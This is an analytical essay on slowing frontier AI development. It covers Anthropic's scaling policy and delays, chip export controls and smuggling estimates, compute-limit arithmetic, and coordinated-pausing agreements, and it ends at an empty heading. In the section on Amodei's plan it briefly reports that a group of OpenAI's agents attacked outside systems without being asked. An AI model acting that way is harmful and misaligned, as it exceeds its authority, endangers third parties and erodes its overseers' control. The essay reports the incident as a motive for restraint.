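Large developers have written procedures for these decisions. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and keeps the sequence of thresholds, evaluation, safeguards and a decision.

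A capability threshold is a level of ability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough for a model. One such threshold is a significant ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns AI research, and Anthropic treats it as crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those staff cost. The second is that AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline. If a normal year multiplied compute by three and algorithmic efficiency by three, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

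The company must then determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, which has become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its earlier AI research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." METR's October estimate, a doubling due mostly to AI assistance, is almost exactly at the current threshold. The estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the policy also requires judging whether the acceleration is likely to continue, and Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, but this is weak evidence of what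 the company had concluded about its models.

For the basic weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, controls on which users get exemptions, continual testing for ways around the filters, and security for the model weights. For automated AI research, it sets out its own plan and a much more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. The plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work that AI searches for threats, and systematic tests of its models' behavior. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, and no outside team, even one backed by a top-tier state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the recommendation alone.

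Internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (discussed below) afterwards. But if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' AI would pose the same dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

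### What companies promise about pausing alone

The February 24, 2026, version of Anthropic's policy removed the pause commitment. Anthropic says the earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development alone without help from regulators.

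In place of the old commitment, Anthropic made promises that depend on what its competitors are doing. These are the two that can require a delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
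| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

The first row commits Anthropic in writing to delay while it has a lead, and specifies when that lead has run out. The table has no row for a close race against careless rivals, the situation that most worries people who study races. Anthropic is not bound to delay in that situation, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table, and version 3.1 made clear that it remains free to pause. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both rows require strong or clear evidence about competitors, so uncertainty tends to leave the company without an obligation.

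The other two leading developers had attached conditions of this kind earlier. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite brought it closer to its rivals, and OpenAI's 2025 wording at least required a public announcement when the company relaxed its requirements.

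In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt common capability limits and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in the measure Pachocki had suggested. Neither company had yet bound itself to such a limit.

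### Fourteen days and six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking regardless of what its rivals did. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

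The other step is a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Researchers can still work with older models, so the rule slows improvement without stopping it.

Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. He assumed, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that no progress happens during each wait. The waits would then add only 84 days (6 × 14) before a catastrophe that he thinks the company could choose not to cause.

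Two days earlier, Amodei had called the wait a "first small step" and an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that he thinks even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, but has not offered to have Anthropic wait that long alone.

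Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid takeoff, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. These delays are well short of Häggström's 84 days, although the endpoints differ. Lifland nonetheless calls the effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practicing the technique. Häggström and Lifland disagree less about the size of the delay than about whether to compare it with no restraint or with stopping altogether.

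The pretraining delay looks larger but probably matters less. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it would be half of a three-month lead. But in Lifland's model it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic did not stop the rest of its research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and needed the computers for later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose a fake. An embedded evaluator would be a more reliable check.

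Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, because those people will still not be working on the next model in February, after the delay has ended. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

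### What pushes against caution

Investors are the obvious source of pressure, especially since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Reuters interpreted the gap between Amodei's 14 days and the 60 to 90 he recommends as a sign of this pressure. Yet the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate caution, because Amodei announced several things at once and a six-week delay may have been too short to worry anyone. Their reaction to a year without a new model would be better evidence.

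Customers can switch to whichever company has the best model, so a developer that delays for long loses revenue it could spend on chips and researchers. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says it doesn't always. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", so it publishes goals for that work and grades itself on them.

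Employees can push a developer toward caution or away from it. Some people join Anthropic because of its caution, and some have resigned because they thought the company was not cautious enough. But researchers who want to work on the most capable systems have reason to leave a company that has fallen behind, and they take their knowledge to its competitors. Competitors also make all the other pressures worse. Customers and researchers can leave only if there is somewhere better to go, and investors worry about a delay mainly because competitors will use the time to advance.

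### The trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic's ownership structure is supposed to give its leaders room to resist pressure. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that control.

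The voting rules give strong protection against public shareholders who dislike a costly delay, because those shareholders can sell but cannot outvote the founders or replace most of the directors. The rules do not protect the company from losing customers or from a falling share price, which would make it harder to raise money and make stock a less attractive way to pay staff.

The arrangement also leaves outside shareholders equally unable to stop the founders if they decide to go faster, even if the shareholders think it reckless. The founders lose control once fewer than three of them have been in the joint company for 90 days, so the arrangement depends on a few people staying as well as on their judgment.

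That leaves the trust as the main check on the founders. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Its greatest power is to refuse approval when Anthropic wants to justify a dangerous step mainly by what its rivals are doing. But the board approves changes to the policy and only consults the trust, so the directors could remove that power over the trust's objection. The trust could then replace a majority of the directors, unless someone had already amended its right to do so, which Fortune reports is possible.

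## Limits on compute, money and talent

Limiting resources can slow even a rival that sees no danger and cannot be reassured. Developers need chips, money and skilled people, and governments have focused mostly on limiting chips.

### Why compute is the easiest input to restrict

Ideas are easy to copy, and an engineer who learns a method at one company can use it at the next. Chips are harder to spread because each one has to be manufactured and can be in only one place at a time. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), only a few companies can manufacture AI chips, which also need specialized memory that is in short supply.

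Frontier developers also need a lot of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Sites of that size use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred. Such a large share is a reason to ask where the servers really were.

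A government can apply a limit at several points between the factory and the user:

| Stage | Who controls it | What a government can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits | Sales and repairs |
| Manufacturing | TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's | Whose designs a factory may accept |
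| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory | Sales to chipmakers |
| Chip sales | Nvidia is the largest seller | Which chips go to which buyers |
| Data centers | Cloud companies and server makers | Size, location and power supply |
| Remote access | Cloud companies | Which customers may rent computing time |

These limits act at different speeds. Blocking sales of chipmaking machines to a country holds back its chip industry for years but does not affect the chips it already has. Cutting off a cloud customer takes effect the same day, though the customer can look for another provider. Local opposition, a form of social pressure, can also stop a data center.

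### What China may buy or rent

Since 2022, the United States has required licenses to export the most powerful AI chips to China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed this policy and began considering applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The US government collects a 25% tariff on these chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

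Few H200s have reached Chinese data centers this way. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, was withholding approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia said in November that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in a single quarter and had then stopped shipping them, but it did not explain why. So the Chinese government, for industrial reasons, restricted the approved chips more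 tightly than Washington did.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Until November, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could generally buy Nvidia servers legally and rent them to Alibaba, as long as neither the buyer nor its parent was headquartered in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it logically inconsistent to restrict sales of chips while letting the same customers use them remotely.

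A rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of this gap. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 each. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by splitting a cluster between buildings. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

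The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. But on December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that controlling only foreign rentals would push Chinese customers toward American data centers.

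### How much smuggling there is

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts. Hardly anyone now disputes that smuggling happens, but estimates of its scale vary widely.

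One way to estimate chip smuggling is to compare trade records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. They acknowledge that such records never match exactly, partly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. The category also includes ordinary servers. They suspect that AI chips are involved because the average server passing through Malaysia or Indonesia costs $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary one.

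Researchers can also add up individual cases. Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022). That is about a quarter of the compute China had legally imported or made itself. Nanos and colleagues, whose data is largely private, think more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At around 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, this would be about a million H100s, over three times Epoch AI's total. The larger figure covers most of another year, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

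Even a single case of alleged smuggling can be hard to settle. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025 and could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The Commerce Department nonetheless put the company on its trade blacklist in November. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies other likely routes, including purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

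The November rule depends heavily on what sellers know about their customers, so it gives dishonest sellers a reason not to ask the questions that honest sellers have a duty to ask. But the rule seems to have frightened the industry. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

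### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, the controls have limited open chip purchases much more than they have limited China's total compute.

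Strict enforcement, which nobody has tried, could therefore make a large difference. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In their scenarios, ending smuggling, unlicensed rentals and H200 sales would make the US lead in 2027 twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 the lead could be anywhere from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mostly on how many chips China can make.

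Huang and others argue that tighter controls would just make China self-sufficient sooner. China is still far from self-sufficient. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict what it most needs to expand. Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s, when a Chinese industry built in response to the controls could supply developers that the United States no longer has leverage over.

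The effect of export controls on Chinese models is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months, within Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months for the largest American leads. American companies also have more money and started earlier, so export controls can't be the only cause of the gap.

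### Restraining a rival

The United States adopted these controls mainly for strategic advantage. CSIS describes them as half of a strategy to widen the compute gap; the other half is building more capacity in the United States and with its allies. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to protect national security while promoting American technology worldwide. The controls restrain a rival but do not limit how fast American frontier companies can move.

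The controls did not slow the growth of AI computing worldwide, whatever their effect on China. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, when the controls began.

The controls could still help with restraint indirectly, by giving the leader more time. Rhodium Group describes this as part of the case that Anthropic and others make for strict controls, on the grounds that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too. But this works only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. If it keeps racing, the controls only change who is ahead. They may also make China less likely to trust a later American offer to slow down together.

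### How better algorithms wear a limit down

Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve. Suppose a leading developer uses an amount of compute *C* to reach some level of capability and then stops. If the compute needed to reach that level halves every *h* months, it falls to *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. A rival limited to a fraction *f* of the leader's compute catches up when the amount needed falls to *fC*, which takes *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

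In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that *h* was about 8 months, based on models from 2012 to 2023. A rival with 10% of the compute would then need about 27 months, and one with 1% would need about 53. The estimate was rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the rival with 10% could need anywhere from 17 to 47 months.

Progress has since become faster, at least at Anthropic, which METR estimates made two years' worth of progress in one. That estimate implies a halving time, *h*, under some assumptions. The example of Anthropic's research threshold used a ninefold yearly gain, which becomes 81-fold at double the pace. If compute still only triples each year, the other 27-fold gain must come from algorithms, and *h* is about 2.5 months. If compute growth sped up too, so that compute and algorithms each contribute a ninefold gain, *h* is about 3.8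 months. METR did not publish either number, and both describe one company's progress. The table shows how many months the rival needs.

| Halving time | 1/6 of the compute | 1/10 | 1/12 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 21 | 27 | 29 | 53 |
| 3.8 months | 10 | 13 | 14 | 25 |
| 2.5 months | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

Each doubling of the gap adds one halving time. The strict enforcement in Rhodium Group's scenario, which widens the gap from sixfold to twelvefold, would therefore add 8 months at the older pace but only 2.5 months at the fastest. That is a small gain for such a large effort, though it is longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic has delayed its next model.

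The formula also assumes that the rival's compute stays the same. If it doubled every 7 months, as the world's has, the rival would gain from more chips as well as better methods. With *h* at 8, it would catch up from 10% in about 12 months instead of 27. A limit therefore has to keep the rival's stock of chips small and stop it from growing. The same calculation gives the lag when neither side stops and both grow at those rates. For a sixfold gap, the lag is just under 10 months, close to Ahmed's nine. This could easily be a coincidence, because national totals are a poor guide to how much compute one company puts into one model.

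A pause could also change *h* itself. Researchers discover better methods by running experiments, so a limit on compute should slow their discoveries. A rival also learns from what the leader publishes and releases, and it would have less to learn from a leader that has stopped. Both effects would make *h* longer. But researchers who can't get more chips have a strong reason to work on efficiency, and they can still use existing AI models to help them. The *h* that matters here is the rival's own, and a company with weaker AI assistants and fewer chips for experiments probably wouldn't improve its methods as fast as Anthropic does.

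To hold capability at a fixed level, a government would have to keep lowering the limit. A cap of 100,000 chips would have to fall to 12,500 after two years if *h* is 8 months, and to about 140 if *h* is 2.5 months. Any treaty cap on training compute would face the same problem. A government can find a site with 100,000 chips from its power bill, but 140 chips fit in an ordinary office building. Carlsmith expects restraint to be hard to sustain for several decades, partly because nobody has a good way to verify limits on research into algorithms.

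### Distillation and theft

A developer can also get around a limit through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of someone else's stronger model. It might send a rival's model a huge number of questions and train on the answers. Its model can then learn some of what the rival used a great deal of compute to discover.

In the formula, distillation acts as a one-time reduction in the compute a rival needs. If it reduced that compute to a quarter, a number chosen only for illustration, it would shorten the wait by two halving times. With *h* at 8 months, the rival with 10% of the compute would catch up in about 11 months instead of 27. If distillation reduced the compute needed to a tenth, that rival wouldn't have to wait at all.

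If a leading developer stops training stronger models but keeps selling access to its best one, competitors can still distill that model. To limit this, the developer can block suspicious accounts, hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, or offer the model only to customers it knows. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation alongside export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers. Distillation is difficult to block because questions asked to train a model can look like any others. But a model that only imitates another will usually not overtake it, so distillation helps competitors catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

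A rival that steals the weights of a finished model gets the model's full capability at once, however little training compute it has. Chip limits would then affect only how many copies the rival could run and how quickly it could build a successor. Stolen research notes or code would also help it build that successor. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included export controls on some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed those controls in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. Export controls wouldn't stop a thief anyway, so protection depends mainly on developers' own security.

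### Whether limits only redirect research

A shortage of chips can hold developers back even when they find more efficient methods, because an unrestricted developer can use the same methods with more chips. This weakens the common objection that developers who can't get more chips will simply find better methods. They do try, and when they succeed, the compute needed for a given result halves in less time. But if efficiency research had been the fastest way forward all along, developers would have had little reason to spend so much on hardware.

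Compute also matters after training. A company that uses AI to do its research needs chips to run each copy of the model, and more chips to test the ideas the copies produce. If two companies had equally capable models but one had ten times the compute, that company would make faster progress. A limit on total compute is therefore harder to get around than a limit on the size of a training run, which a developer can get around by moving its chips to later stages of training or to running more copies for longer. Rules on how a company may divide its compute are meant to prevent this.

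The objection would be right if someone found a way to build dangerous AI with very little compute. A chip limit would then restrain almost nobody, and it would have given researchers a reason to look for such a method. Nobody can rule this out, so a compute limit is a poor choice as the only safeguard, but the time gained before such a discovery may still be useful. If unused chips pile up in the meantime, progress could also jump when the limit ends, a problem known as an overhang.

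### Money

AI development depends on a willingness to spend heavily. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies' capital investment exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and would rise by 75% in 2026, which would bring it to more than $700 billion. The largest companies can pay for much of this with profits from their other businesses. A company that mainly sells AI has to raise more of the money from investors and lenders, so it would have to cut spending sooner if they lost confidence.

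The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was a small test of this. By early December, Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak. A long slump could leave companies without enough money to finish their data centers, but spending already under contract continues for some time after prices fall. Huang also resigned from Nvidia and came back during those weeks, so its share price doesn't reflect only how investors feel about AI. Share prices alone can't show whether anyone trained a smaller model as a result of the fall.

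Even a severe crash would be a crude form of restraint. It would slow development whether or not the next step was dangerous, and the slowdown would end when investors regained confidence, even if no one had made AI safer. A company short of money might also cut its safety research before cutting the products that bring in revenue.

Governments can aim financial limits more precisely. Since January 2025, for example, the United States has restricted American investment in some Chinese chip and AI companies. Banks can have a similar effect without being ordered to stop lending. Nanos and colleagues write that after the November chip rule, banks reportedly paused loans for Southeast Asian data centers with Chinese tenants. Even a lender unconcerned with AI safety has reason to refuse a loan for a data center that may soon lose its main customer. Money is easier to replace than chips, though,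 because a Chinese developer that loses American investors can look for Chinese ones or ask the state, but Blackwell chips come only from Nvidia.

### Talent

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so losing a small number of them can set a company back. The United States limited the expertise available to China's chip industry in 2022, when its export controls also barred American citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips there without a license. Such a rule restrains people who want to keep living in or returning to the United States, but not engineers who trained in China and stayed.

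Immigration limits mostly move researchers from one country to another. In September 2025, for instance, the US government set a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, with the stated purpose of protecting American workers. If a fee like this leads a researcher to take a job in London instead of San Francisco, it slows American developers somewhat but may not slow the rest of the field. If the researcher goes to Beijing, a rival gains. The effect on the pace of AI depends on where people go and what they work on, which visa totals don't show.

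Limits on hiring, such as noncompete agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor for some time, could slow the spread of recent methods between companies. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce these agreements. Strengthening them would protect the leading company's advantage, but it would also make it harder to leave a reckless company for a careful one and would restrict people's right to change jobs.

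Restricting talent will probably also matter less as AI does more of the research. A company that is short of engineers can run more copies of a model instead, if it has the chips.

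## Voluntary agreements between companies

Companies can promise one another to test their models and shelve any that fail, without waiting for legislation. A limit on chips can't make a developer do either, though it applies whether or not the developer agrees. The main difficulty with voluntary promises is giving anyone a reason to believe them.

### What makes a promise between rivals credible

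An agreement needs to name the event that triggers it, such as a model failing a particular test. The promised action has to be specific enough that outsiders would notice if it didn't happen, such as "we will stop training this model" rather than "we will develop AI responsibly". Someone has to be able to check whether the company kept its promise, and the company has to face consequences if it didn't.

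The penalty for breaking an agreement may just be that the other companies go back to racing. A conditional promise ("we will slow down if they do") works this way, which makes it less risky than an unconditional one. In the worked game between two countries, which applies equally well to companies, a player that slowed unconditionally risked losing 0.21 if its rival rushed, so it had to be more than 84% sure the rival would slow too. If it could see at once that the rival was rushing, and respond, it would avoid that loss, and slowing would be the better bet at any level of trust above zero.

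Monitoring is imperfect, so suppose a player has a probability *d* of catching a rival's cheating in time to rejoin the race without loss. The expected loss from facing a cheat falls to 0.21 × (1 − *d*). If *d* is 50%, the trust a player needs to slow down drops from 84% to 72%, and if *d* is 90%, it drops to 34%. The two governments that rushed despite each being 80% sure of the other would both have slowed if each had a roughly one-in-four chance of catching the other.

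Checking for violations also deters them. In the version of the game where the shared order is worth only 0.5, a company gets 0.45 by keeping the agreement and 0.50 by secretly breaking it. But if its rival finds out and resumes racing, the cheating company gets only 0.29, the value of both rushing. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement if the chance of discovery is above about 24%. These numbers are illustrative, and a lot depends on whether the rival finds out in time. A company that discovers a rival's secret training run after six months has already lost those six months. A false alarm could also end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

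Conditional promises can also fail to slow anyone down. If each of five companies promises to slow down once the other four do, all five can keep their promises without slowing down. Somebody has to set a time when the promises take effect together. Many treaties do this by coming into force once a set number of countries have ratified them.

### A template from 2023

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tie that moment to a test result. Their scheme has five steps:

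1. Developers or outside testers evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing similar models. It also releases none of them, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
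3. The developer or an auditor notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The steps repeat each time a model fails, but unlike under a general moratorium, companies are free to carry on between failures. The pauses are also less disruptive than they might seem if companies plan for them by lining up other work for their chips and not promising release dates in advance.

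Alaga and Schuett leave two important definitions open: what counts as failing a test, and which models count as "similar". The bar for failure should be high because a pause is very intrusive, but if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. To judge similarity, they suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or compute, but they set no thresholds. A company whose rival has just failed a test has a strong incentive to argue that its own model is not similar, so I expect most disputes to be about that definition.

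The first step would now be the hardest to carry out, because evaluators find it harder than they did in 2023 to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The incidents of 2026 also had more to do with models' unprompted behavior than with their abilities. Alaga and Schuett expected that their scheme could extend to alignment tests but did not work out how.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in what makes a developer pause:

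| Version | Why a developer pauses | Who could check | Cost of not pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers, or an outside body the developer lets in | Bad publicity |
| Collective agreement | It has promised the other participants | An outside body with agreed powers to see documents and interview staff | Liability for breach, if the agreement is a binding contract |
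| Mutual auditor | It has agreed to pause if any model the shared auditor tests fails | The auditor | Liability under the contract with the auditor |
| Legal requirement | The law demands it | A regulator | Fines and other penalties |

The first version needs nobody's permission, and even a company outside the scheme might feel some pressure once the public knew others had paused. The third has a practical advantage over the second because a single auditor already knows every participant's results and can notify them all under a standard clause in its contracts, so rivals don't have to negotiate with one another during a crisis.

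In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That statement is easy to agree with, however, because "sufficiently" leaves the threshold undefined. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, each after its own incidents, they took something like the second step, but no agreement obliged other developers to take the third.

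### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, had already tried a broad agreement at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the level at which a risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

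On paper, the commitments set a trigger and a strong action. But each company chose its own trigger, nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, including some that had joined the commitments after the summit. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests. Google said it was honoring its commitments. No one had the authority to settle the dispute, so it ended there.

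The promise to stop in the Seoul commitments applied even if rivals continued, so a company that kept it could fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic later added conditions about rivals to their own policies. A conditional promise is easier to keep, but only if companies can find out what their rivals are doing, and the Seoul commitments gave them no way to do so.

### Amodei's three steps

The plan Amodei published in September 2026 starts with that problem. In the first step, each frontier company accepts embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third extends coordination to authoritarian governments, especially China's, as far as verification allows. The steps don't have to happen strictly in order, and Anthropic committed only to the first.

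Amodei called for this after two developments. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. He wants every frontier company to act as if that incident had happened to it. He thinks delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. He also makes the usual argument for a conditional promise, that developers who slow down together can do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

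Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the call to slow down. This was a change for an industry whose leaders had mostly competed to go faster, but supporting a slower pace in general is a much weaker commitment than accepting a particular limit. The document that their companies signed later that month does not limit the rate of progress. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent on the day of the signing. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The common capability limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November would be much closer to Amodei's second step.

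### The White House Accord

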